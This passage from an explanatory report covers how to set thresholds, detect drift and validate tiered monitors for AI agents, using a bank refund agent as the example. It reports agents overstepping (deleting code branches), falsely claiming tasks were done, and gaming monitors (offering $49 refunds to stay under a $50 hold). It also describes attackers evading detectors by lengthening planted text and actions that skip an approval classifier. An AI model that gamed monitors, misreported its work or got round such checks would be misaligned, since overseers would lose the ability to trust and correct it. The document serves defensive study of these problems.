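Until it has that data, the bank could work the cost calculation in reverse to find how often flags must be harmful for each response to be worthwhile. With the original figures, reviewing is worthwhile if at least one flag in 780 is harmful, and suspending without a review is worthwhile only if at least one in 12 is. After a few hundred reviews, the bank would know whether one in 12 is plausible, but it would need many more to test one in 780.

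### The matched bootstrap

Statistical distances usually have no accompanying estimate of p, so their thresholds tend to be based on how often a normal agent would exceed them. Narayanan and Nagaraj set the alarm threshold δ this way for D, which measures how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from the approved reasoning.

D compares two averages, and even an unchanged agent gets a D above zero, because two random samples almost never have the same average. To find out how large D gets by chance, they use a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws random samples from existing data. For an agent in the highest inherent risk class, with 500 approved chains of thought and a window of 100 recent ones, it works as follows:

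1. Pick a chain at random from the approved 500, put it back, and repeat until there are 500 picks. Some chains will appear several times and others not at all. The average of their embeddings stands in for the approved baseline.
2. Pick another 100 in the same way. Their average stands in for the recent work of an unchanged agent.
3. Calculate D between the two averages.
4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times, and set δ at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

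The bootstrap is "matched" because its samples are the same sizes as those in the real check. A simpler method would split the 500 approved chains into two halves and compare them. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this method flagged about 90% of normal agents in the highest class, instead of the intended 5%.

The mistake is in the sample sizes. The average value of D for an unchanged agent is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes.

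| Inherent risk class | Half-split comparison | Real comparison | Half-split threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 | Too low |
| Middle | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020 | 1/200 + 1/100 = 0.015 | Too high |
| Lowest | 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.080 | 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.030 | Far too high |

In the highest class, D is on average 50% larger in a real check than in the half-split comparison. This is enough to flag nine normal agents in ten because D combines small random differences across 128 dimensions in the simulation, and their sum is fairly stable. If the noise is the same in every dimension, 95% of half-split values fall below about 1.2 times their average. A normal agent's D in a real check averages 1.5 times the half-split average, so it nearly always exceeds the threshold.

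In the lowest class, the half-split method gave a δ of 0.126, compared with about 0.052 from the matched bootstrap. One agent with artificial drift therefore went only to review, when the matched threshold would have put it in quarantine.

Even with matched sample sizes, the bootstrap can underestimate the noise because it treats each chain of thought as independent, and Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that real ones may not be. If a faulty product causes the refund agent's 100 cases to arrive in groups of five near-identical ones, the window contains only about as much information as 20 independent cases. The noise would then be about 1/500 + 1/20 = 0.052, more than four times what the bootstrap assumes. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest a block bootstrap, which keeps neighbouring runs together when it draws its samples.

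The bootstrap also assumes that normal work resembles the approved sample. This is unlikely, because their own rules require the sample to include unusual cases and hostile inputs, which are presumably much rarer among real customers. A normal agent might exceed δ on its first day just because real requests are more ordinary than its tests. The bank could avoid this by setting δ from a trial period on real requests, with staff checking the agent's work.

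### The false-alarm budgets and the 1.5 multiplier

Narayanan and Nagaraj set the false-alarm budget at 5% for the highest inherent risk class, 1% for the middle class and 10% for the lowest. They describe the budgets as a trade-off between the number of alerts and the monitor's sensitivity, but don't explain why the budgets follow this order.

A larger budget makes a monitor more sensitive, so the cost calculation suggests giving the largest review budget to the most dangerous agents, where a missed fault does the most harm. Here, however, the least dangerous agents have the largest budget, and the middle class has the smallest. If a bank had 40 normal agents in each class and checked them daily, it would average 2 flags a day from the highest class, 0.4 from the middle and 4 from the lowest, so reviewers would spend most of their time on the least dangerous agents. The sample sizes partly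 offset this, because larger samples are less noisy, and δ still rises from about 0.02 in the highest class to 0.03 in the middle and 0.05 in the lowest.

*CURA* (2026) gives some idea of how many more failures a monitor catches when it is allowed more false alarms. It monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen, and sets its alarm threshold from successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. With a false-alarm budget of 10% of successful runs, it caught 41% of failures, and with 20% it caught 56%. Suppose 1,000 runs include 10 failures. Doubling the budget would catch about 1.5 more of them and add up to 99 false alarms, or 66 for each extra failure caught. At $100 a review, that is $6,600 per extra failure caught, which is worth paying if a failure costs $100,000 but not if it costs $1,000.

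The quarantine threshold of 1.5δ has even less support than the budgets. Narayanan and Nagaraj list 1.5 as a default for all three classes and say that quarantine should require a value too large to plausibly be due to chance. They never derive the multiplier or compare it with alternatives.

The multiplier's effect depends on how the embeddings vary. If noise were spread evenly over 128 dimensions, as in the simulation, a normal agent would almost never reach 1.5δ. But the embeddings of a real agent's reasoning may vary mainly in a few directions, because most of its cases are alike. With ten such directions, a normal agent would pass 1.5δ by chance in about 0.2% of checks in the highest class, 0.01% in the middle and 0.8% in the lowest. The same multiplier would therefore give each class a different rate of wrongful quarantine.

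The bank would do better to give quarantine its own false-alarm budget and read the threshold from the same bootstrap results. For a budget of 0.1%, the 1,000 repetitions would be too few, since the threshold would depend on the one or two largest values. The bank could run 100,000 instead, which would take little compute because the bootstrap reuses stored embeddings and doesn't run the agent again.

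### Checking the same agent again and again

A 5% false-alarm budget applies to a single check. A bank that tests 200 normal agents every day should expect ten false alarms a day, which would cost $1,000 at $100 a review. A normal agent would pass 20 independent checks without a flag only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

Daily checks usually aren't independent, since they share data. If an agent handles 20 cases a day and D uses the last 100, four-fifths of today's window was also in yesterday's, so false alarms come in runs of several days. An unresolved review leads to quarantine after two days in the highest class, but the unusual cases behind a false alarm could take five days to leave the window, so a reviewer who waits for D to fall would miss the deadline.

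One common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two breaches in a row, which the Institute of Operational Risk calls a "repetitive touch" trigger. If each check has a 5% chance of a false breach and the checks are independent, two in a row would occur only 0.25% of the time. But waiting delays every real alarm, and it reduces false alarms much less when the two windows overlap.

Repeated testing can raise many false alarms. Many companies use one AI model to judge the answers of another, and Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied how to detect changes in the judge. The usual approach repeats a standard significance test at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

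Sequential methods are built for repeated checks. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Page in 1954. It adds up small deviations over time, so a modest change that lasts can trigger an alarm even if no single day looks unusual. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies it to groups of agents, and its formula amounts to:

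new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's value − normal value − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches a set level. For the refund agent, the normal refund share is 20% and the allowance might be 0.6 percentage points. If the share is 21.9% on the first day, the sum rises to 1.3 (21.9 − 20 − 0.6). A share of 20.3% on the second day reduces it to 1.0, and 22.4% on the third raises it to 2.8.

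At 1,000 independent calls a day, the refund share has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With an alarm height of 6.3 points, CUSUM would raise a false alarm on a normal agent about once every two and a half years. If the true share rose to 21.3%, CUSUM would detect the change after about ten days on average. A daily cut-off with the same false-alarm rate would be about 23.9% and would take about 50 days to detect the same change.

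*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to how surprising a tool-using agent's behaviour is. But choosing an alarm threshold that gives CUSUM a particular false-alarm rate requires knowing how the indicator normally varies. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that the classic ways of setting this threshold assume a known or simple pattern of variation, which is unrealistic for the text a generative model receives and produces. CUSUM is therefore easier to justify for the refund share than for the agent's reasoning.

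Betting methods need weaker assumptions. Li's version starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes part of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. For the refund agent, each refund could multiply the money by 1.8 and every other call by 0.8. If refunds make up 20% of calls, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If the share rises to 32%, the money should reach $20 after about 80 calls. A rise to 22% would go unnoticed with stakes this large. Smaller stakes could detect it, but only after about 2,500 calls.

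This guarantee holds only if 20% is the right expectation at each step, given everything that came before. Refunds usually follow lookups, so the bank should bet on completed cases instead of single calls.

Li also tested a Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to CUSUM. It stayed within its false-alarm budget, but when a real change made the judge more lenient, the detector caught it only 8% of the time. This result covers one detector and one kind of change, so it doesn't show that CUSUM generally performs poorly.

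A bank shouldn't carry its thresholds over from one model to another, whichever method it uses. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarm rules developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. After a model update, the bank should recalculate its thresholds as well as its baseline.

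### Drift that stays below the threshold

Slow drift can continue without ever crossing a threshold if the baseline moves with the agent. Suppose the refund share rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, and the bank compares each day with the average of the previous 30. That average stays about 3.1 points behind the current share. If amber starts at 4 points above the baseline, the agent will stay green while its refund share climbs from 20% to 32% in 60 days. With a fixed baseline of 20%, it would reach amber on day 20.

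Doyle-Spare gives a hypothetical example in which an agent rates a high-risk bank customer as low-risk. Many signals that looked routine have gradually changed the agent's definition of "high risk", and none of its steps crossed a threshold. Her pre-execution gate could catch this only because it compares the agent's definition with one the bank has fixed in advance.

A fixed baseline also flags legitimate change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates the trade-off between fixed and moving baselines in simulations of agents that learn from one another. Monitors with fixed baselines raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, while monitors with moving baselines let a malicious agent slowly change its behaviour undetected. A monitor with a moving baseline can detect a lasting shift only until its window fills with data from after the shift.

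CUSUM can miss slow attackers if it takes its normal value from recent data. With a fixed normal value, it adds up legitimate changes along with harmful ones. Helm and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch every slow attacker.

Thresholds that adjust themselves have a similar weakness. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* proposes changing the alarm threshold automatically to keep the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. The printed formula appears to have a sign error, since it raises the threshold after a step without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm. Even with the sign corrected, the method can't distinguish false alarms from real ones, so if the refund agent began to drift and alarms became more frequent, the threshold would rise until they were rare again.

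The EBA does not let banks automatically relax their own warning thresholds when supervisors temporarily relax requirements in a crisis. Banks need a good reason and the supervisor's agreement. The refund bank could apply the same principle when a busy season pushes its agent into amber. It should find out why the share has risen before it changes the baseline, and someone other than the agent's owner should approve the change.

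Even carefully approved changes can add up to a large one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem as "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before and still pass. In its simulations, simple approval rules often let the software get gradually worse. If each new version may perform up to 3% worse than the last, ten approvals could reduce performance by 26%. The paper proposes controlling the number or proportion of bad approvals over the whole series of changes.

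The refund bank could use a simpler cumulative limit. It might let the risk team approve new baselines as long as the refund share stays within five percentage points of the original 20%, and require a full new approval beyond that.

The Institute of Operational Risk suggests two other triggers that would help. A trend trigger responds to several rises in a row, such as open complaints going from 50 to 60, 70 and 80 when the threshold is 100. A near-miss trigger responds when more than four readings in a year come within 10% of a threshold. The near-miss trigger is aimed at managers who let a problem grow until it almost breaches the threshold, but it would also catch an agent that stays just inside green.

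None of these triggers shows whether the agent or its customers have changed. Li checks an AI judge by having it regularly score a fixed set of examples that people have already scored, so only a change in the judge can move the results. The bank could likewise give the refund agent the same 200 prepared cases every week, in a test environment and without access to its notes from earlier weeks. If it refunds more of them than before, the agent has changed. If its answers stay the same while its live refund share rises, the cause is more likely a change in customers' requests or in the notes and data the agent uses at work.

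## How can a tier model be validated?

Before the bank relies on the indicators, thresholds and responses it has chosen for its refund agent, it needs evidence that the indicators detect deviation, that agents in higher tiers do more harm on average, and that the responses reduce the harm. Each of these claims needs its own test, because one can be true while another is false. For example, an indicator might reliably detect a harmless change in the agent's behavior. Or the red tier might correctly identify the dangerous cases, but the response might do little to reduce the harm because the manager on call takes an hour to suspend the agent.

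*Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for agents and tests detection and response separately. On a synthetic test set, the detector had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen deviating prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 92% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers gave six language models 20 prompts that invited bad behaviour, with and without the detector's warning, and had a seventh model grade the answers. The warning made five of the six models better at refusing to invent past events. Its effect on whether models checked before acting, or refused destructive commands, varied by vendor. The same warning may therefore stop helping if a bank changes its model.

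### Five tests for a tier model

The bank could run five tests, starting with those that put no customers at risk.

| Test | What to report | Who should be independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of past logs | Share of known incidents flagged, false alarms per 1,000 checks, delay before the first flag | The people who label incidents shouldn't see the tiers |
| Planted deviations | Detection rate and delay at each size of deviation | The people who plant them shouldn't have built the indicators |
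| Shadow operation | False alarms per week, agreement between reviewers | Reviewers shouldn't report to the agent's owner |
| Response drills | Time from reading to containment, payments made in between | Staff on call shouldn't know when the drill is |
| Review of missed cases | Share of green cases that were harmful | Auditors shouldn't belong to the team that set the thresholds |

**Replay** means running the tier rules over old logs to see whether they would have flagged incidents the bank already knows about. The bank has to set the thresholds beforehand, using different data. It also needs a good record of incidents to test against. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped, for example by deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and the bank could keep a similar log.

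The result of a replay depends on how many normal cases it includes and what kind they are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, far more than a bank is likely to see. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if attacks made up 2% of sessions. It also wrongly flagged 39% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. The bank should therefore replay whole weeks of traffic, including odd but legitimate refunds.

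**Planted deviations** should come in several sizes. With 1,000 independent calls a day, the daily cut-off of 23.9% for the refund share would flag a rise in the true share from 20% to 22% on only about 7% of days. It would flag a rise to 24% on 53% of days, and a rise to 26% on about 93%. A bank that planted only a rise to 32% would report near-perfect detection without learning how often the cut-off misses smaller rises.

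Planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, in Anthropic's tests the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases but 17% of 52 real ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%, but even the low end is higher than the synthetic rate.

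**Shadow operation** means calculating the tiers on live work without acting on them. Reviewers then judge the flagged cases, ideally mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know which were flagged. At least two reviewers should judge each case, since false-alarm counts mean little if reviewers disagree about what is a false alarm. Agreement is usually measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), three language models classified why agents had broken their authorised limits, and kappa was only 0.085. The bank would have to check an AI reviewer against people before using it, even though it may be cheap.

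Agreement on severity needs a strict definition too. *DART* (2026), a study of harmful changes in language models' answers, compared an AI judge's severity ratings with people's. The ratings matched exactly in 68.6% of cases and were within one level in 92.2%. If a three-tier scale used the within-one-level measure, a red case rated amber would count as agreement.

Shadow operation can also show how much harm reviewers find relative to the time they spend. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. When each method was limited to flagging 10% of runs, a small trained detector found 72% of these false claims, the best language-model judge found 13%, and random selection would have found 10%.

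**Drills** test the people and systems that carry out the response. The bank could inject a red reading into the monitor and time each step until the payment tool stops working. At 30 refunds a minute averaging $150, every minute of delay puts another $4,500 at risk. At least one drill should be at night or on a weekend, and the bank should report the slowest time as well as the typical one.

**The review of missed cases** is the easiest test to neglect because nobody has a reason to open a green case. Suppose 10,000 checks produce 9,700 green readings, 250 amber and 50 red, and reviewers find 45 harmful cases among the amber and red ones. If the bank stops there, it may conclude that it caught every harmful case. But if auditors read 300 random green cases and find one that is harmful, that suggests about 32 harmful cases among all the green ones, so the checks would have caught only about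 58% of harmful cases. This estimate is rough, since one harmful case in a sample of 300 is consistent with anything from about 1 to 180 among all the green cases.

Reports from staff and customers provide another check. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so this check can't find the misses that worry a bank most, which are those that neither the monitor nor a person would notice.

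### The 17-agent simulation

The two-stage rule for review and quarantine has been through only one of these tests, a simulation with planted deviations. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents without running any language model. Instead of embedding real reasoning, their program drew random 128-dimensional vectors scattered around a direction assigned to each agent. It compared each agent's recent vectors with a baseline and set the thresholds with the matched bootstrap.

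Narayanan and Nagaraj planted drift in the failed trade execution agent and the six agents its failure had blocked, and added none to the other ten. The table shows D, the drift in reasoning, as a multiple of the alarm threshold δ.

| Group | Agents | D ÷ δ | Within bounds | Review | Quarantine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planted drift | 10 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted drift | 7 | 3.3 to 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

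The monitor classified every agent correctly, which shows that the calculation works as designed on data that fit its assumptions. But the test was easy, and no agent reached amber, the middle tier. The planted drift had a size of 0.60 at right angles to the original direction, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. Quarantine for the middle class of agents begins at about 17 degrees. Based on the published thresholds, a drift between roughly 0.12 and 0.22 would have sent a typical agent in that class to review. Testing several drift sizes in and around that range could have shown how often the rule confuses green with amber and amber with red.

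The choice of agents is also a problem because the drifted agents were exactly those that the failure had blocked, which makes the drift monitor and the blocking rule appear to confirm each other. In a real failure, some dependent agents might carry on normally, and an unrelated agent might drift for other reasons. A better test would introduce drift at random and check how well the two methods agreed.

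The samples are also small. If a monitor misses 35% of drifted agents, it still has about a 5% chance of catching seven out of seven (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). Seven detections can't rule out a miss rate of up to 35% at 95% confidence. Likewise, ten normal agents without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The bank would need 59 detections in a row to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

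These limits assume that the cases are independent and alike, but the false-alarm budgets differed by class, at 5%, 1% and 10%. If the monitor met its budgets exactly, the chance of no alarm among the ten normal agents would be about 55%. If its true false-alarm rates were twice as high, the chance would still be 28%, so the absence of alarms is only weak evidence that the thresholds control false alarms.

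Running the simulation thousands of times with different random numbers would make the sample large enough and take very little compute. But the vectors would still come from the same generator, not from real agents.

### A test against human judgement

A harder test uses real text and human judges. Russell (2026), in *When Workflows Stay Stable but Meaning Moves in Agentic Analyst Pipelines*, studied a problem in systems that summarise news for analysts. An event can keep the same label on a dashboard while the coverage changes from, say, an accident to an attack. Russell collected 1,032 headlines and snippets about ten families of events and grouped them into 37 one-day windows. Two people who couldn't see the metrics judged whether the story had changed since the previous window. Once their disagreements were settled, 17 windows had a shift and 20 did not.

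The best metric, with an AUROC of 0.909, combined how far a window's embedding had moved from the first window's with how much its key terms differed from the previous window's. If the 37 windows were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1, but windows about the same event aren't independent. The best language model, GPT-5.5, raised no false alarms but missed 8 of the 17 shifts.

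The two people agreed with the final labels more than any language model did, with kappas of 0.67 and 0.78 against 0.55 for GPT-5.5. However, this comparison favours the people because their own answers largely determined those labels. Their kappa with each other was 0.57, about the same as GPT-5.5's kappa with the final labels.

Russell also sorted windows into four classes by whether each of the two measurements was high or low, much as a tier model would. The results show how good detection can still produce poor tiers:

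| Distance moved | Change in key terms | Windows | Share with a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | 10 | 20% |
| Low | High | 5 | 60% |
| High | Low | 5 | 80% |
| High | High | 10 | 80% |

The study proposes letting the first class pass without review, though two of the ten windows in that class contained a shift. The class in which both measurements were high had no more shifts than the class in which only the distance was high. With so few windows, the true rates could differ a lot from these, but a bank should look for the same pattern in its own data. If amber cases are as harmful as red ones, the boundary between them is in the wrong place.

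Russell set the threshold for the combined metric on the same 37 windows used to test it and calls its accuracy exploratory. The study also didn't test deployed agents. The shifts were in the news itself, so an agent that was working properly would have shown them too. The equivalent for the refund bank would be detecting a change in customers' requests.

### Tests on agents in service

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's test of a system that detects and responds to misbehaviour in coding agents used by thousands of the company's developers. Language-model classifiers found misbehaviour in 29% of 42,920 sessions sampled over five weeks. The most common kinds were ignoring the user's instructions and repeatedly calling tools incorrectly. When the system detects a problem, it adds advice to the agent's conversation, such as a reminder of the original task.

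Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 91% of the sessions with one intervention, as judged by a language model. This figure has no comparison group, and they note that some agents recovered before the advice could have helped. Their other two experiments are more informative because they compare agents with and without the intervention.

In the first, the system checked for misbehaviour in two groups of sessions but gave advice in only one. It flagged 18.6% of checks without the advice and 15.1% with it. The difference has a p-value of 0.00003 if all 8,032 checks are independent, but they came from only 1,470 sessions. If the checks within a session always gave the same result, the p-value would be about 0.08. The true value is probably between the two.

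The second was a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half. With the intervention, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. These gains are small compared with the 91% recovery rate, partly because the trial included every session, even those that needed no help. They are still the best evidence here for the third claim because they measure the effect of the response. Misbehaviour in this trial meant departing from a user's request, getting stuck in loops or repeatedly misusing tools, and the response was advice. The trial therefore doesn't show whether suspending an agent that has left its approved state prevents losses.

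The refund bank could run a similar trial for amber. When the agent turns amber, the bank could randomly either require approval for refunds above $50 or let the agent continue while a person reviews it, then compare how much money goes to the wrong people under each response. It shouldn't randomise red, because withholding containment could be expensive. It would have to test the red tier using drills and past incidents instead.

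Auto mode in Claude Code is a second example, and its results depend heavily on the test. Besides the 17% miss rate, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests. BestHub describes a separate stress test on operations tasks, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, with instructions of varying clarity. In that test, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that should have been blocked (115 of 142) and stopped 20% of the acceptable ones.

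The published totals imply that 51 of those 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action skip it. This is a strong reason to test a whole tier model as well as its parts. If refunds made through an old payment route bypass the bank's gate, testing the gate alone won't reveal the gap.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes attacks by internal and outside testers, a controlled study with 1,053 paid participants and an analysis of real sessions. The company says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. The benchmark was an average user clicking through prompts, which may be a low bar for an agent that sends money.

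### How people and agents learn to keep an indicator green

Validation can also become out of date because people respond to the indicators. The refund agent's owner loses service whenever the agent turns red, and so has a reason to keep it green. Even a developer who isn't trying to cheat, but has to lower a high D, may adjust the prompt until the agent's reasoning sounds like the approved sample again, without changing which refunds it pays.

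An agent can learn the same habit. If the refund agent keeps notes, it might record that refunds above $50 are held during amber periods and start offering $49. If the bank later trains a new version on runs that stayed green, training will favour runs that look normal to the monitor, including bad ones it missed.

Outsiders also adapt. Marín and Chaudhary describe four ways in which agents degrade, one of which is that attackers learn an agent's limits and stay just inside them. Abbasi and colleagues found that some of their simple detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can influence. When the researchers lengthened the planted text, one detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

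One reply is for the bank to hide some indicators from the owner. For example, it could show the owner the refund share but keep private the share of refunds for parcels that the courier recorded as delivered. If the visible indicator stays green while the private one rises, somebody should investigate. A private measure stops being useful once the owner works out what it is, so the bank would need several and should change them from time to time.

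Random audits are harder to evade, because nobody knows in advance which cases the auditors will read. If 2% of the refunds paid while the agent was in the green tier were wrongful, an auditor who read 149 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditors need their own access to the evidence. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the risk team to be able to read the logs without going through the business that runs the agent.

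A person, or software outside the agent, should decide what the agent's approval covers. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, by having them write approval records for software that depended on several files. The agents calculated the hashes correctly but chose different sets of files. In one case, Claude Code recorded only the main file in 4 of its 8 runs, so a later change to one of the others would have gone unnoticed.

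Marín and Chaudhary add a rule that when thresholds adjust automatically, the changes may make the controls stricter but never looser. This prevents an attacker from loosening the controls by feeding the monitor harmless cases. But every false alarm may leave the agent a little more restricted, so a person has to review the limits regularly and loosen them where the evidence allows.

### When to validate again

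The earlier rules on reinstatement cover the agent, but the tier model also needs revalidation, because an agent can pass all its tests while the thresholds used to monitor it have become wrong. The bank doesn't have to repeat the full validation each time.

| Event | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | Baseline, thresholds and planted deviations |
| New embedding model | The same, for measures of reasoning |
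| Changed prompt or refund policy | Planted cases for the rules that changed |
| New tool or data source | Replay and planted deviations that use it |
| Lasting change in customers or volume | Shadow operation, to measure false alarms again |
| New staff, shifts or payment system | Response drills |
| Harmful case that stayed green | Every test, with that case added to the replay |
| A year without any of these | Every test |

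A tier model needs to be validated again when an agent's language model changes, even if the new one is better. Meta's figures, from Nanda and colleagues, compare agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Opus ignored instructions in 13.2% of sessions, compared with 18.7% for Sonnet, but got stuck in loops in 3.6%, compared with 2.2%. After a switch from Sonnet to Opus, an alarm for loops that was tuned on Sonnet would have gone off more often, and one for ignored instructions less often.

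New tools can make alert thresholds unreliable. Abbasi and colleagues simulated unfamiliar tools by hiding more and more tool names from their detectors. When all the names were hidden, one detector flagged 66% of harmless sessions, up from 19%, and another flagged 74%, up from under 5%. Training a detector to cope with missing tool names largely prevented this, but the researchers still advise checking thresholds on local traffic before trusting an alert.

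Some events in the table don't appear in the bank's own change log. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose version checks that would run hourly for the highest inherent risk class, daily for the middle class and weekly for the lowest. An agent in the lowest class could therefore run for almost a week on a new model with thresholds meant for the old one. The yearly repeat would eventually catch a change that the provider didn't announce, but the bank could catch it sooner by running a small set of planted deviations every week and investigating whenever the detection rate changes.

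## What have tiered indicators achieved in banking, nuclear power and hospitals?

Deviation tiers for AI agents have no operating record yet, but three other fields have for years divided measurements into bands and assigned a fixed response to each. Bank supervisors use the bands to test the models that estimate trading losses, the US nuclear regulator uses them to decide how closely to inspect each reactor, and British hospitals use them to find patients who are getting worse. In all three fields, there is better evidence that the bands identify problems than that the responses reduce them.

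### The traffic-light test of bank models

Each day, a bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies calculates its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is $10 million and the bank then loses $12 million in a day, supervisors count an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks by the number of exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (amber in later versions) and ten or more in the red zone.

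A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, but chance makes the number vary. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

For k = 0 this is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The table sums the probabilities for each zone, using figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. It also covers faulty models, whose losses stay within the estimate on fewer than 99% of days.

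| Days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions therefore has a 44% chance of staying green. A model whose loss estimates cover only 97% of days still has a 13% chance, even though those estimates would be about 19% too low if profits and losses were normally distributed.

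The false-alarm rate is also higher than the rule suggests. The Committee starts yellow at five exceptions, the first number whose cumulative probability reaches 95%. The false-alarm rate is 10.8% rather than 5% because the 95% includes years with exactly five exceptions, which are already yellow. Starting at six would have cut the rate to 4.1%, but the model that covers 98% of days would then have stayed green 61.6% of the time. The Committee rejected a single threshold because no number of exceptions keeps both false alarms and missed inaccurate models low.

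The response is to raise the multiplier that supervisors use to calculate how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* gives the current values, which are in almost the same proportions as the 1996 values.

| Exceptions | Addition to the 1996 multiplier of 3 | Current multiplier | Increase over green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 1.50 | None |
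| 5 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The Committee chose these increases to correct the shortfall in a bank's risk estimate that the number of exceptions implies. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the bank would have to raise its estimate by about 14% to restore 99% coverage.

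Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the yellow zone had to accept the increase unless it could show that its model was sound, for example by showing that unusually volatile markets had caused the exceptions. In the red zone the increase was meant to be automatic, and the only excuse was an extraordinary shift in the markets that had caused many exceptions at once. This excuse matters because the calculation assumes that days are independent, which isn't true in a crisis.

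The current rules also apply to individual trading desks. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year, or more than 30 on a looser test at the 97.5% level, loses the right to use its own model and must calculate its capital with the regulator's standard method. A second test, with its own green, amber and red zones, compares the profits and losses that the desk's risk model produces with those from revaluing its positions. A desk that falls into the red zone can return to its own model only when it is back in the green zone and has met its limits on exceptions for the past 12 months.

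The boundaries at five and ten exceptions have lasted since 1996, so supervisors evidently find them workable. But the Committee justifies them with probability tables and offers no evidence that the higher capital charges led banks to build better models. The scheme's main achievement is that its expected error rates are known, at least when its assumptions hold.

The refund bank could copy this part almost directly. If it accepts a 1% error rate in its agent's refunds, it could check 250 refunds at random and use the same boundaries. If it checked 2,500 instead, the same 95% rule would start amber at 33 errors, and an agent with a 2% error rate would stay green only about 0.4% of the time. At 30 refunds a minute, the agent would produce that sample in 83 minutes, while a trading model would need ten years. But a reviewer who spent two minutes on each refund would need 83 hours. Some errors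 would also be discovered only when a customer or courier complained, whereas a bank knows its trading loss by the next day.

### Nuclear power and the Action Matrix

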